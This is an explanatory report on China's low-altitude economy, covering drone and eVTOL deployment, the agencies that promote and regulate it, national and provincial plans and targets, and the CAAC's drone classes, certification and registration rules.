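# China's low-altitude economy: rapid deployment of autonomous aircraft and safety regulation

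## What is the low-altitude economy, and who regulates it?

The low-altitude economy is the Chinese government's name for the business and public services that aircraft, with or without a pilot on board, carry out close to the ground. Officials usually set the upper limit at 1,000 metres above the surface. In some regions it reaches 3,000 metres, according to *Taking Off*, a briefing by Kong (2026) for the East Asian Institute in Singapore. Kong traces the activity to 1951, when planes of a civil aviation administration that still reported to the military sprayed insecticide over Guangzhou to kill mosquitoes, but the phrase first appeared in a national planning document in February 2021. By 2026 the government was calling the sector an "emerging pillar industry", according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). A revised Civil Aviation Law that mentions the low-altitude economy by name took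 effect on 1 July that year.

### What flies

Most of the aircraft are drones, which have no pilot on board and carry cargo, cameras or spray tanks rather than passengers. Their most established use is farming. In Fangzheng, a rice-growing county in the north-east, more than 150 drones spray the paddies, and each covers 20 to 33 hectares a day, about 20 to 30 times what a person can spray by hand. These figures, reported in *How drones are reshaping China's low-altitude economy* (杨, 2026), come from a county official whose job is to promote farm machinery, so they are probably on the high side.

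Delivery gets more attention. 新华网's *【低空经济动态观察】第一期* (2026), a digest from the state news agency Xinhua, reported in November 2026 that the food-delivery company Meituan had more than 50 drone routes in Shenzhen and over 1.4 million delivery flights. Traffic is much lighter elsewhere. The island district of Putuo in Zhoushan has 33 drone routes and averages just over 38 flights a day, or just over one per route, but drones there carry 15% of the seafood that leaves the islands.

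Cities and utilities use drones for observation. Wuhan's drone network had flown 190,000 kilometres by late 2025 and supplies images to more than a dozen government agencies, including planners and police. Developers have also tested the Changying-8, a seven-tonne-class cargo drone that can carry 3.5 tonnes and use a runway as short as 200 metres (ChinaTechNews, *Drone Surge Across China Expands*, 2026).

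The low-altitude economy also includes crewed helicopters and light aircraft. They do survey work, sightseeing and some passenger transport, such as a helicopter line between Shanghai's Pudong airport and nearby Kunshan. In July 2025, 801 companies flew crewed aircraft and more than 19,900 flew drones, according to industry figures cited by Xinhua reporter 唐 (2025).

The newest aircraft in the sector are eVTOLs, electric aircraft that take off and land vertically. Some carry freight, such as the AR-E800, an 800-kilogram-class cargo model that first flew in December 2025. Others carry passengers, either with a pilot or, like the EH216-S from the Guangzhou company EHang, without one on board. Passenger eVTOLs draw the headlines but account for a tiny share of the sector's flight hours.

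### How much flying there is

The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) certifies civil aircraft and operators and oversees their safety. It counted 1.27 million registered drones at the end of 2023, according to China Daily (2024). By the end of 2025 there were 3.287 million, and drones flew 45.3 million hours that year, up almost 70% from 2024, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Drone flights in China rose nearly 70% in 2025 over 2024* (2026). The latest figures, from a CAAC meeting on 15 July 2026, are more than 4.788 million registered drones and 26.4 million flight hours in the first half of the year, according to 第一财经's *民航局：上半年全行业完成运输总周转量833.7亿吨公里、旅客运输量3.8亿人次* (2026). Adding BCCCI's mid-2025 figures allows a comparison of the first halves of three years.

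| January to June | Registered drones at the end of June | Flight hours in the half-year | Hours per registered drone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 1.88 million | 9.82 million | 5.2 | China Daily |
| 2025 | 2.726 million | 24.47 million | 9.0 | BCCCI |
| 2026 | 4.788 million | 26.41 million | 5.5 | 第一财经 |

In the last row, the number of registered drones rose by 76% in the year to June 2026, while flight hours rose by only 8%, after growing by 149% the year before. Part of the explanation may be that since 1 May 2026 a mandatory national standard has required owners to register a drone before they can activate it, which would bring in machines that people would otherwise have flown without registering. If so, the jump in registrations overstates the growth of the fleet, and the hours are the better guide to activity. However, the CAAC's total hours for 2024 cover only flights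 "within the statistical scope", according to 环球网's *民航局发布两项无人机强制性国家标准*, so the true total is higher by an unknown amount.

Even with that caution, drones now account for most flight hours in China. Traditional general aviation, meaning crewed flying outside the airlines, came to 1.218 million hours in 2025, according to Xinhua's *2025年我国民航旅客运输量达7.7亿人次* (叶 and 王, 2026). Drones flew about 37 times as many hours. In the first half of 2026, they flew nearly four times as many hours as the country's airlines, though an hour of flight by a small camera drone does not pose the same hazard as an hour by a full airliner. At the busiest moment of 2024, 26,000 drones were in the air. Shanghai had about 220,000 registered drones and more than 3.2 million drone flights in 2025, or nearly 9,000 a day, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to implement new drone regulations* (2026).

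### Who does what

Certified aircraft still need airspace to fly in. The Central Air Traffic Management Commission sets national airspace policy and ranks above the civil and military authorities. Below it, the air force organises flight control nationwide, and the CAAC's controllers direct civil traffic in the routes and zones assigned to them. In November 2025 the commission also issued common technical requirements for the computer platforms that national, provincial and city authorities are to use to register and monitor low-altitude flights.

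The CAAC is responsible for the safety of civil aviation. It approves designs, factories, individual aircraft and operators, and its regional offices inspect them. It sits under the Ministry of Transport, which is why many of the rules are issued in that ministry's name. One of them, 交通运输部's *民用航空安全管理规定* (2025), in force since July 2026, gives the CAAC unified supervision of civil aviation safety. The drafters evidently expected gaps, because the rule also covers risks not yet assigned to any office. For new kinds of business, it gives the lead to whichever office is in charge of the matter, has the main role in it or is closest to it. These three tests can point to different offices within the same bureaucracy, and they don't settle disputes with the police or a city government.

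Two ministries are responsible for promoting growth. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner, writes the strategy and has had a department for the low-altitude economy since December 2024. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology deals with the manufacturers. In November 2026 an official there called safety the first consideration and said that cargo should come before passengers, separated airspace before shared airspace, and outlying areas before city centres, according to 每日经济新闻's *工业和信息化部：积极稳妥推进低空装备产业安全发展* (2026).

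The police are responsible for stopping dangerous and illegal flights, and they have expanded quickly to do it. The Ministry of Public Security now has a drone security bureau, and provinces, cities and at least one county have opened their own units (尚 2026, *新机构接连亮相，专管这件事*). According to *北京加強管制「黑飛」公安部成立「無人機安全防控局」* (愛傳媒 2026), a Taiwanese outlet's summary of mainland and Hong Kong press reports, the planner's development department came first, the police bureau followed roughly a year later, and the CAAC's low-altitude safety department opened only in May 2026. The CAAC had regulated drones through its other departments long before that, so the sequence shows only where Beijing added new staff.

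Local governments have land, money and growth targets of their own, and they handle much of the administration on the ground, but they don't control airspace or certification. In Shanghai, for example, under 上海市人民政府办公厅's *上海市民用无人驾驶航空器飞行安全管理暂行办法* (2025), the city's interim measures on drone safety, the transport department gathers operators' requests for airspace and supervises the city's flight-service agency, while the police help handle flight applications and investigate violations. The opening article lists the measures' purposes as healthy growth of the drone industry and the protection of aviation, public and national security. Kong finds the national picture less orderly, with overlapping local authorities and supervision that varies from region to region.

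### The four approvals

An eVTOL needs four approvals from the CAAC before it can carry paying passengers. The approvals are easy to confuse, and company announcements do not always distinguish them clearly.

A type certificate records the regulator's finding, based on calculations, ground tests and test flights, that a design meets its safety requirements. Where no existing standard fits, as with the first pilotless passenger aircraft, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) writes special conditions for that one design, so the finding is reliable only if those conditions cover the design's risks. The finding also applies only within operating limits, such as height, weather and place, which the CAAC lists in a public annex called the type certificate data sheet.

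A production certificate allows a company to manufacture the certified design in series. Before granting it, inspectors examine the factory's suppliers, quality checks and records. This provides no new information about the design, so a well-run factory can pass inspection and still reproduce a design flaw in every aircraft.

The airworthiness certificate covers a single aircraft and confirms that it matches the certified design and is safe to fly. The aircraft's condition after two years of hard use depends on maintenance.

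An operator certificate allows a company to run flights with given aircraft, staff and procedures. The CAAC issues one when it is satisfied with the company's training, manuals and managers for the kind of flying the company applied to do. The certificate does not open any airspace, and it is not evidence that flights will be safe in places or conditions the company never proposed. According to CGTN, two companies received China's first operator certificates for pilotless passenger aircraft in March 2025.

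A new type of aircraft has no long accident record, so regulators base the four approvals on analysis and a limited amount of test flying, and learn the rest once it is in service. Most drones never go through all four. The 2024 drone regulations exempt the smaller classes from airworthiness approval. The transport ministry's licensing rules for general aviation companies, 交通运输部's *通用航空运营许可程序规定* (2026), do not cover drone operators, who fall under the 2024 regulations and the CAAC's drone rules.

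China is short of the specialists needed for certification, according to Zhu Keli, who heads a research institute on the low-altitude economy. He lists the shortage among the sector's problems in 经济参考报's *法治护航 低空经济步入发展新阶段* (2026). His account is more believable because he is otherwise enthusiastic about the new law.

### How autonomous the aircraft are

The word "unmanned" covers three kinds of flight. In remotely piloted flight, a person steers the whole time, watching the aircraft or its camera feed. On a pre-programmed route, the aircraft flies itself along a path that people set before take-off, while a crew on the ground supervises and can tell it to wait, turn back or land. Drone deliveries generally work this way, and so does the EH216-S. In the third kind, the aircraft would choose its own path, or its own response to something unplanned, without waiting for a person to approve.

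The boundaries of autonomy are not sharp. An ordinary camera drone that loses its radio link will often fly home unaided, but it follows a rule that somebody set in advance. Much of what is called AI in this sector is not used to steer aircraft. In the lychee orchards of Dongguan, software uses drone photographs to forecast disease. In Chongqing, it turns pictures of cracked pavements and broken streetlights into repair requests.

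Operators have a financial incentive, though, to let one person watch more aircraft and leave more to the software. Each extra drone adds work in dispatching, route coordination and fault handling, as 经济日报's *算好低空经济协同账* (2026) points out, and the wages can use up what the drone earns. More autonomy changes the regulator's job, because inspectors can list what an aircraft on a fixed route is supposed to do and test each item, but no such list exists for software that makes its own decisions. Chinese rules still assume a human controller, and the identification signal that drones must now transmit includes the controller's location.

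### Promoter and policeman

The CAAC both promotes the low-altitude economy and decides which aircraft are safe. Its head, Song Zhiyong, has written that civil aviation must treat the promotion of the low-altitude economy as a "major political task", according to 新华网's digest. The agency's new low-altitude safety department has the same tension between promotion and safety. Xinhua's *China's civil aviation regulator sets up low-altitude safety department* (2026) lists its duties as writing development plans, coordinating safety with development and building flight-service platforms. The police promote the industry too. In July 2026 a senior official of the public security ministry said that his colleagues had visited drone companies and were pressing the aviation authorities for more open airspace and simpler approvals, according to 科技日报's *公安部：严打无人机“黑飞”乱象，推动“一登二查三申请”合规飞行* (2026). The state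 is also a customer, through its power utilities, aerospace companies and police forces.

The state that wants this industry to grow must also restrain it when something is unsafe, and there is a reasonable case that it can do both. A fatal crash would set the industry back years, so a government promoting it has its own reason to be careful. A planner that can call on every ministry at once may also fit rules to a new technology faster than scattered agencies would. Zhu argues that the revised law, which combines promotion with graded supervision, can end the familiar cycle of chaos when officials loosen control and paralysis when they tighten it.

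The worry is about close cases, because an inspector who doubts a design works for an agency whose chief has called the sector's growth a political task, and there is no independent regulator. In *中国低空经济政策演进及区域差异*, 杜, 谭 and colleagues (2025) analysed policy texts up to February 2025 and found a shift from a focus on safety to an equal weight on safety and development. Growth has already outpaced at least one basic tool of oversight, the surveillance of low-flying drones. China's own delegation called effective surveillance of them "an urgent problem to be addressed" in *Civil Unmanned Aircraft System Operational Identification Progress in China*, a July 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body. The paper gives May 2029 as the date by which every drone covered by the new identification standard must fully comply.

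## What do the national plans ask for, and how do they push local governments?

In five years, the low-altitude economy went from its first mention in a national plan to being called an "emerging pillar industry". The central government at first described the sector only as a source of growth and added safety requirements later. It left numerical targets mostly to provinces and cities.

### How the wording changed

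The low-altitude economy first appeared in a national plan in the *National Comprehensive Three-dimensional Transportation Network Planning Outline* (2021), a transport strategy that runs to 2035. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued it on 24 February 2021 (Changing Transport, 2021). Nearly all of it concerns railways, roads, ports and airports. It mentions the low-altitude economy once, at the end of a list of four "economies" that transport should help to develop. A footnote to the English translation puts the upper limit of low-altitude airspace in some regions at 4,000 metres, above the 3,000 that Kong gives. The outline's safety chapter covers infrastructure, emergency rescue and dangerous goods, but not low-flying aircraft. The outline sets no target for the sector and names no ministry to oversee it.

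Party leaders made the sector a priority in December 2023 at the Central Economic Work Conference, their annual meeting to set economic policy for the coming year. They called for several "strategic emerging industries" and gave biomanufacturing, commercial spaceflight and the low-altitude economy as examples. In the government work report to the legislature in March 2024, the premier kept the three examples and called them "new growth engines". Both wordings appear in Huanqiu's *首次写入政府工作报告* (2024), and neither mentions safety.

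A few words like these can prompt many local governments to act. Nearly 30 provinces and cities included the low-altitude economy in their work reports for 2024, according to Kong. Provincial assemblies usually meet in January, so many of those reports probably came out a few weeks after the December conference, before any ministry had explained what the sector was supposed to build.

The ministries of industry, science and finance and the CAAC released the *Plan to Uplift Innovative Application of General Aviation Equipment* (*通用航空装备创新应用实施方案*, 2024) on 27 March 2024 (Li, 2024). The plan runs to 2030. By 2027 the four agencies want drone delivery and air rescue at scale, commercial city air transport, at least 20 demonstration projects that other places can copy, and at least ten leading companies. By 2030 they want passenger networks that combine short-haul flights with eVTOLs, drone delivery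 from trunk routes to the doorstep, and a market on the scale of a trillion yuan.

The equipment plan also covers safety in far more detail than earlier documents. It calls for engineering work on battery failure, crash safety, secure data links, and keeping aircraft inside their assigned airspace and visible to surveillance. One of its 20 tasks is to develop a safety testing system, with third-party laboratories for drones and reliability assessments for eVTOLs.

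The schedule is the weak point. The agencies want the safety testing system "basically established" by 2027, which is also their deadline for the commercial city flights that depend on it. The plan treats certification as an industry milestone and sets a task of getting eVTOLs and other new aircraft certified. The CAAC, which decides whether they pass, signed the plan. The agencies want manufacturers and certifiers to work more closely on standards. This makes sense because manufacturers know best how their machines fail, but it also lets applicants help write the standards that inspectors will apply to them.

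Some of the technical goals were well beyond what the industry could achieve. The plan calls for mass production of aviation batteries that store 400 watt-hours per kilogram. Two years later, CGTN reported that eVTOLs need at least that much and that current batteries reach about 285. Batteries that store less energy leave an aircraft with a smaller reserve if it has to divert.

The NDRC set up its department for the sector in December 2024. Kong lists its duties as drafting strategy and long-term plans, proposing policies and coordinating major issues. The list does not include safety, but the department's notices from its first two months covered safety supervision and risk management, along with expert forums and infrastructure planning.

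The wording changed again in 2025. 谢 (2026), in *低空经济“下半场”，长空正待*, a commentary on Huanqiu, describes three annual steps: a "growth engine" in 2024, an "emerging industry" with an emphasis on safety in 2025, and a pillar industry in 2026. The Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, had called for faster growth of industrial clusters in several fields, including the low-altitude economy, as Wang (2026) reports in *Low-altitude economy needs institutional guarantees*. The final 15th Five-Year Plan (2026), which Hubei Daily (2026) printed on 14 March, leaves the sector off the list of industries to speed up and instead has a separate clause on promoting its "healthy and orderly" development. In the same month, the government work report raised the sector's status by naming it an emerging pillar industry alongside integrated circuits and biomedicine.

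"Healthy and orderly" is a stock phrase of Chinese planning that the drafters also used for international air cargo, so it is easy to read too much into it. The practical commitments in the same chapter matter more. The chapter calls for finer management of low airspace, more capacity to certify aircraft, stronger protection for low-altitude flights, and legislation for the sector (the revised Civil Aviation Law followed in July). Certifiers are in short supply, but the chapter gives no staff numbers or budget for adding more. It also calls for quick and convenient market entry for new kinds of business, and for trials of "sandbox" regulation, in which companies test a service under looser rules within set limits.

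The economic plans started from the opposite side, with growth alone, and moved towards the equal weighting of safety and development that 杜, 谭 and colleagues describe.

### From national plan to local target

None of these national documents assigns an output target to a province. The Five-Year Plan's implementation rules are stricter about safety than about industry. Officials must divide up responsibility for safety tasks and see that each part is done, but they are to advance industrial development by creating good conditions for it.

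Funding works differently because, under the same rules, projects follow the plan, and funds and land go to those projects. Central spending goes first to the plan's major tasks, and financial policy is to support its priority fields. Each province must submit its development plan to the NDRC, which checks it against the national one. A province therefore improves its chances of funding by including the low-altitude economy in its plan, and it has little reason to make modest promises.

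The equipment plan encouraged this by naming places. It lists the Yangtze River Delta, the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao area, Chengdu and Chongqing, Jiangxi, Hunan and Shaanxi for manufacturing clusters, and Shanxi, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Henan, Hunan, Hainan and Xinjiang for tourism, air sports and private flying. Other lists cover delivery and rescue. Most provincial governments therefore had reason to think the plan applied to them.

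The Shenzhen municipal government's plan for take-off and landing sites is based on national, provincial and city documents, which include both safety rules and promotion plans. It cites the national drone regulations, the equipment plan, Guangdong's action plan for 2024 to 2026, and the city's own regulations for promoting the industry. District governments then adapt the plan's near-term projects to local conditions.

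Provinces and cities chose their own measures of the sector. Shanghai's 2024 action plan has a target for the "core industry", while Beijing's draft action plan for 2024 to 2027 includes the growth that the sector should bring to the city's whole economy. Jiangxi, an old centre of aircraft manufacturing, also includes growth that the sector "drives", according to a Huanqiu report.

| Place | Target in yuan | Deadline | What the figure measures | Source |
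|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guangdong | 300 billion | 2026 | low-altitude output | Kong |
| Jiangxi | over 200 billion | 2026 | growth that the sector drives | Huanqiu |
| Beijing | over 100 billion | 2027 | growth that the sector drives | Beijing's draft plan |
| Shanghai | at least 50 billion | 2027 | size of the core industry | Shanghai's plan |
| Hainan | over 30 billion | 2026 | low-altitude output value | Kong |

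These figures can't be added up or ranked. Shanghai's target is a quarter of Jiangxi's, but the gap is probably due more to different definitions than to differences between the two places' aircraft industries.

How a target is measured also affects how much pressure it puts on safety. An official who has to show that the sector "drove" 100 billion yuan of growth can do so by counting generously, which adds no safety risk, but a production target requires building aircraft. Shanghai's plan includes capacity to build more than 100 tonne-class electric passenger aircraft a year, and none of them can carry a paying passenger until the CAAC has certified the design. Sichuan's targets are for infrastructure, with 20 general aviation airports and more than 100 eVTOL sites by 2027, while Chongqing wanted flight hours to grow by over 20% by 2025, according to Kong.

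### Bonds, subsidies and state companies

Local governments pay for much of the infrastructure with special bonds, which they are supposed to repay from the projects' income. In December 2024 the State Council's general office made it easier to use these bonds as project capital, the share of the cost that an owner must put up before banks lend the rest. It allowed this for emerging industries, including low-altitude infrastructure, and raised the share of a province's special bonds that may serve as project capital from 25% to 30%, according to Kong. Suppose a city plans a 500-million-yuan network of landing sites and must put up a fifth of the cost. It can now raise that 100 million yuan by issuing bonds and borrow the other 400 million from banks, so debt would finance the whole network. Repayment would then depend on traffic, and Kong describes the market as limited mainly to farming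 and experimental transport.

The initial cost of low-altitude infrastructure is modest for each city. The consultancy iResearch (2025), in *规则的天空*, estimated it at 200 to 600 million yuan. The figure needs some caution because consultancies sell advice on such projects, but even if a hundred cities each spent that much, the total would be 20 to 60 billion yuan, a small fraction of the market that officials forecast.

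Subsidies go to companies. According to *顶层设计不断完善 低空经济“蓄势待发”* (张, 2025), Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, supports firms that move there, along with their research and first uses of the aircraft. At a drone park in Ganzhou, in Jiangxi, one manufacturer that moved from Shenzhen in July 2023 told Huanqiu that its output had since grown tenfold. In 2025 the park attracted 34 companies, nine of them manufacturers, and its turnover passed 1.5 billion yuan. That is less than 1% of the growth that Jiangxi expects from the sector by 2026. Some of it is also business that Shenzhen lost, since a company that moves for better terms shifts activity from one city to another.

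The state also invests as an owner. iResearch distinguishes investment led by state capital from investment led by the market, and the equipment plan encourages leasing companies with several kinds of shareholder. The founder of one state-funded maker of passenger drones told China Economic Review (2026), in *The low-altitude economy*, that such drones would be flying over China's major cities within three or four years. A city that owns part of a manufacturer or operator loses money when that company's aircraft are grounded, and the city's police and transport officials help oversee the flights.

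### Warnings against a rush

Beijing has warned against overbuilding, mostly in general terms. The Five-Year Plan calls for infrastructure to be built only moderately ahead of demand and tells officials to avoid wasteful public investment. It promises action against "involution", the Chinese term for self-defeating competition, and a list of practices that local governments may not use when competing for investors. It also bars new hidden local government debt. None of these passages names the low-altitude economy, so a provincial governor can read them as applying to other industries.

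Guidance on the sector itself has been milder. According to Huanqiu, the State Council's general office asked for a "steady and orderly" expansion of low-altitude uses and for private capital to enter infrastructure in an orderly way. An industry study on a commerce ministry website, *我国低空装备产业发展现状与趋势展望* (2025), lists regional imbalance, misallocated resources and an incomplete system for managing safety risks among the sector's problems. Kong compares the situation with the early years of electric cars in China and blames unbalanced development on the lack of a cohesive national plan. The Five-Year Plan, released two weeks after Kong's briefing, includes a few clauses on the sector, but they hardly amount to a cohesive plan.

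### What the market forecasts count

The CAAC, which oversees the sector's safety, expects the low-altitude economy to grow from 1.5 trillion yuan in 2025 to 3.5 trillion in 2035, or about 9% a year. CCID Consulting, which belongs to a research centre under the industry ministry, estimated it at 506 billion yuan in 2023 and expected about 1 trillion in 2026. Steady growth between those figures, about 25% a year, would put 2025 at roughly 800 billion, just over half the CAAC's figure.

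The longer-term forecasts are also inconsistent. CGTN reports a government claim that the market could quadruple by 2030. Quadrupling CCID's 2023 figure gives about 2 trillion yuan, close to a forecast in Huanqiu's *今年我国低空经济市场规模预计将达1.5万亿元* (2025), a report from an aviation industry conference. Quadrupling the CAAC's 1.5 trillion gives 6 trillion, far above the CAAC's own forecast for 2035.

The disagreement comes largely from the definition. Huanqiu describes the low-altitude economy as "comprehensive" economic activity driven by low-altitude flights, including development in related fields. CAAC deputy head Han Jun counts infrastructure, flight services, and aircraft design and manufacture, with uses across farming, industry and services. It is a matter of judgement how much of a farm's harvest or a courier's revenue to include in the total.

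The figures for hardware are more reliable. Xin Guobin, a vice-minister of industry, said that output of civil aviation products passed 160 billion yuan in 2024, up 23.6%, according to Huanqiu. Another year of growth at that rate would bring it to about 200 billion in 2025, or 13% of the 1.5 trillion that the same article gives for the whole sector. Most of the rest would have to come from services, construction and knock-on effects. To show the growth of low-altitude logistics, the article cites more than 140 new cargo routes in 2024 and the 48 billion orders of the whole on-demand delivery industry, but it does not separate out the orders that drones carried.

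Passenger eVTOLs add little to any of these totals so far. Dong Ming, founder of the eVTOL maker Volant Aerotech, hopes for 10 billion yuan in revenue within three to five years. But he says in *Innovation takes flight in boost to low-altitude biz* (China Daily, 2026) that the sector's prosperity must rest on proven commercial viability, and that achieving it is the key challenge. China Economic Review is more sceptical and compares the promised city flights to the full convertibility of China's currency, which is always said to be a few years away.

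### Why Beijing wants it

Officials most often cite growth as their motive, and the plans support this. The Five-Year Plan describes weak demand and strong supply, and its remedies include "low-altitude consumption", listed with cruises, yachts and camping. Han Jun stresses the long supply chain, which means that each aircraft creates work for many other firms. The equipment plan presents the sector as a new advantage for China's aircraft industry and calls on companies to seek certification abroad and help write international rules. Luo Jun, who directs a low-altitude innovation centre in Sichuan, says that no mature foreign model exists and that China must build its rules and business models from scratch, according to the Shaanxi provincial government's *Chinese localities to boost low-altitude economy during 15th Five-Year period*. The lack of a foreign model is an opportunity for those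 who want China to set global standards, but it also means that regulators can't learn from another country's accident record.

Public service is another motive, and the equipment plan puts air rescue first among its demonstration projects. Kong also cites technological competitiveness as a motive, but notes that the sector still depends on foreign chips, components and even tyres.

It is harder to establish that defence is a goal. Beijing's draft plan includes "combining peacetime and wartime" among its guiding principles and aims for national leadership in countering hostile drones. Wang reports that the Party's recommendations asked for more national security capacity in new domains, including low-altitude airspace, which most likely means protection against intruders. The Five-Year Plan's military chapters call for faster development of unmanned combat forces, a "green channel" for civilian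 technology to enter the armed forces, and major infrastructure that meets defence requirements. But those chapters don't mention the low-altitude economy, and the equipment plan contains no military goal.

The published plans contain no evidence that military need drove the decision to promote the sector or shaped the output targets. Drone factories, landing sites and a network that tracks everything below 1,000 metres would still be useful to an army, and Chinese policy generally favours dual civilian and military use.

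## What rules must a drone and its operator meet?

Drones do most of the flying that the national plans aim to expand, and two sets of rules have governed them since 1 January 2024. The State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, jointly issued one set, the *Interim Regulations on Unmanned Aircraft Flight Management* (2023), so it binds military air traffic controllers as well as civilian agencies. The regulations divide drones into five classes and specify the approvals that makers, owners and pilots need for each.

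The procedures are in a longer rule, *民用无人驾驶航空器运行安全管理规则* (2024), better known as CCAR-92. The Ministry of Transport issued it and the CAAC applies it. It covers pilot licences, registration, certification of designs and factories, traffic services and operator certificates. The regulations are called "interim" but have no end date. Both they and CCAR-92 remained in force after the Civil Aviation Law was revised, according to the transport ministry's licensing rules of July 2026.

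### Five classes of drone

The classes depend mainly on weight. Take-off weight includes whatever the drone is carrying.

| Class | Main limits | Type certificate | Pilot's licence | Operator certificate (organisations only) | Liability insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | under 0.25 kg empty; up to 50 m high and 40 km/h | no | no | no | commercial flights |
| Light | up to 4 kg empty and 7 kg at take-off; up to 100 km/h | no | no | yes | commercial flights |
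| Small | up to 15 kg empty and 25 kg at take-off | no | yes | yes | all flights |
| Medium | up to 150 kg at take-off | yes | yes | yes | all flights |
| Large | over 150 kg at take-off | yes | yes | yes | all flights |

The three lightest classes also require that a person be able to take control at any moment of the flight. A drone without this override belongs to the medium class by default if it weighs no more than 150 kilograms at take-off. Read literally, the regulations would require airworthiness approval for a two-kilogram drone that nobody could override, just as for a 100-kilogram one. It isn't clear how the smaller drone's maker would get that approval, because the type certificate categories in CCAR-92 start at 25 kilograms. The regulations encourage companies to combine drones with artificial intelligence but don't explain how the override condition would apply to software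 that reacts faster than a person can.

Makers of medium and large drones can apply for one of three categories of type certificate. A drone that carries people, enters airspace shared with crewed aircraft or flies over densely populated areas needs a "normal" certificate, or a "transport" one if it is very large. The "restricted" category is for drones that do none of these things. Until 26 November 2026, makers with designs from before 2024 had an easier route, a safety assessment leading to a special airworthiness certificate with limits on use.

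A crop-spraying drone of up to 150 kilograms needs no operator certificate when it works over farmland in suitable airspace, and its pilot needs only training and a test from the manufacturer instead of a licence. To qualify, the drone must be built for farm work and be incapable of flying above 30 metres, faster than 50 kilometres an hour or more than two kilometres from its controller. These exceptions don't cover the drone's design, so a 100-kilogram sprayer still needs a type certificate. This division is sensible because a heavy drone over an empty field mainly endangers the people working beside it.

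### Open, specific and certified flights

CCAR-92 classifies flights as well as aircraft, because the same drone may be more dangerous over a school than over a rice paddy. Flights in the open category carry little risk, and their operators only have to follow general rules. In the specific category, operators must also work out how to reduce the particular risks of each flight before flying. The certified category covers high-risk flights, and their operators must meet all the rule's requirements and prepare a complete set of safety measures.

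Flights by micro drones, light drones in suitable airspace and ordinary farm drones automatically fall into the open category. Flights automatically fall into the certified category if they carry people or dangerous goods, if a large drone crosses a densely populated area, or if they follow international instrument flight rules. The CAAC decides the category of any other flight by assessing what the operator plans to do.

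### A hobby drone

A one-kilogram camera drone is in the light class. Someone who buys one to film holidays must register it on the CAAC's online platform before activating it, giving their legal identity, contact details, and information about the drone and its intended use. Ordinary flights need no other approval, and the owner needs no licence or insurance, provided the flights aren't commercial. The owner must know how to handle the drone and understand the risk warnings, and a child may fly it only with a competent adult present.

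Nobody assesses the risk of each flight because the drafters of the rules decided in advance that a drone of this weight and speed poses little risk in suitable airspace. That judgement doesn't cover flying over a crowd, dropping an object or steering from a moving vehicle. For any of these, the owner must apply to the air traffic authorities by noon on the day before, and the authorities must reply by nine that evening. To fly above 120 metres, the owner must apply in the same way and have passed a theory test.

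The rules are less clear about flying beyond visual range, which camera drones can easily do. One clause of an article in CCAR-92 exempts pilots of light drones from licences. Another clause requires anyone who flies a drone beyond visual range to hold either a small- or medium-drone licence with an extra rating, or a large-drone licence, which already covers such flights. The article does not state which clause applies to light drones, and on a strict reading many hobbyists are flying without a licence they need.

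The requirements also depend on the user. An estate agency that buys the same drone to photograph houses in the same airspace needs an operator certificate and liability insurance.

### A delivery drone on a city route

Suppose a company wants to deliver meals three kilometres across a city with a drone that weighs 20 kilograms at take-off. The drone is in the small class, so it needs no type certificate. It must meet product quality law and the mandatory national standards, and have geofencing software that keeps it out of prohibited areas.

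The pilots need licences with a rating for flights beyond visual range. To qualify, they must pass theory and practical exams, and have no history of drug use and no conviction in the past five years for certain deliberate crimes. A licence lasts six years, with a skills check every two years that recent flying experience can replace.

When the company applies for its operator certificate, it submits its manuals, its contracts for staff and aircraft, a description of the planned flights, a report assessing their risks, and test results. The CAAC examines these and checks whether the company can operate safely. A route like this would normally fall into the specific category. The CAAC then attaches operating specifications to the certificate, which set the conditions under which the company may fly. A regional office handles applications for routes that fit a standard scenario, and the CAAC's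 headquarters handles the rest unless it delegates them. A decision is due within 20 working days, but the count pauses if the company and the CAAC disagree about the risks and the CAAC calls in experts.

For drones of up to 25 kilograms, this assessment is the only point at which the CAAC looks closely at whether the aircraft is safe for the job, and it relies on evidence from the applicant. There is a good argument for this approach, because the harm a falling drone can do depends heavily on what is below it, and a design certificate would not cover the route. But a 20-kilogram drone falling on a pavement can kill someone, and the assessment's value depends on how well officials can check a company's own estimate of how often its drones fail.

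The weight limit also gives companies a reason to keep their drones light. A 26-kilogram delivery drone would be in the medium class and need a type certificate, while a slightly lighter one would not. To cross a densely populated area, the heavier drone would need a normal certificate, because a restricted one does not allow such flights.

Small drones can usually fly in suitable airspace without an application, but delivery drones often don't qualify for this exemption. Operators must apply, even below 120 metres, if the drone relays its control signal through mobile phone masts or the internet, or if it drops its cargo. For a regular route, the operator can apply for long-term approval. It must then file its flight plans by noon the day before and confirm with the air traffic authorities an hour before take-off.

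To fly a drone out of sight, the operator must subscribe to a service that shows other drones nearby. In crowded areas, the operator must also receive data on how many people are on the ground. If the drone uses a public route, a traffic service must keep it apart from other aircraft. Providers of these services may not operate drones themselves, so they cannot give priority to their own deliveries.

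The rules for reporting faults are weaker. The holder of a type certificate must report a confirmed defect to the CAAC within 48 hours. A small-drone operator who finds a dangerous fault during maintenance must tell the manufacturer, but telling the CAAC is voluntary. If the operator is also the manufacturer, the compulsory report stays within the company. If something goes wrong in flight and causes a safety problem, the operator must inform the air traffic authorities within 24 hours of landing. The CAAC is therefore most likely to miss faults that have not yet caused a safety problem.

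### Registration before the first flight

Since 1 May 2026, two mandatory national standards have added technical controls to these legal duties. The CAAC led the work on both with the State Administration for Market Regulation, the product standards agency.

Since 2024, CCAR-92 has required manufacturers to build drones that work only after registration, and a new standard sets out how the check must run. Code of China's *Registration and activation requirements for civil unmanned aircraft* (2025), a draft English translation, describes the steps. The owner registers the drone with the CAAC and then starts activation on the drone or its controller. The drone contacts the manufacturer's computer system, which requests the drone's status from the CAAC's system. The CAAC's system returns "normal", "cancelled" or "no record", and the manufacturer's system activates the drone only if the status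 is "normal". The drone can also query the CAAC's system directly. It can't take off before activation or after deactivation.

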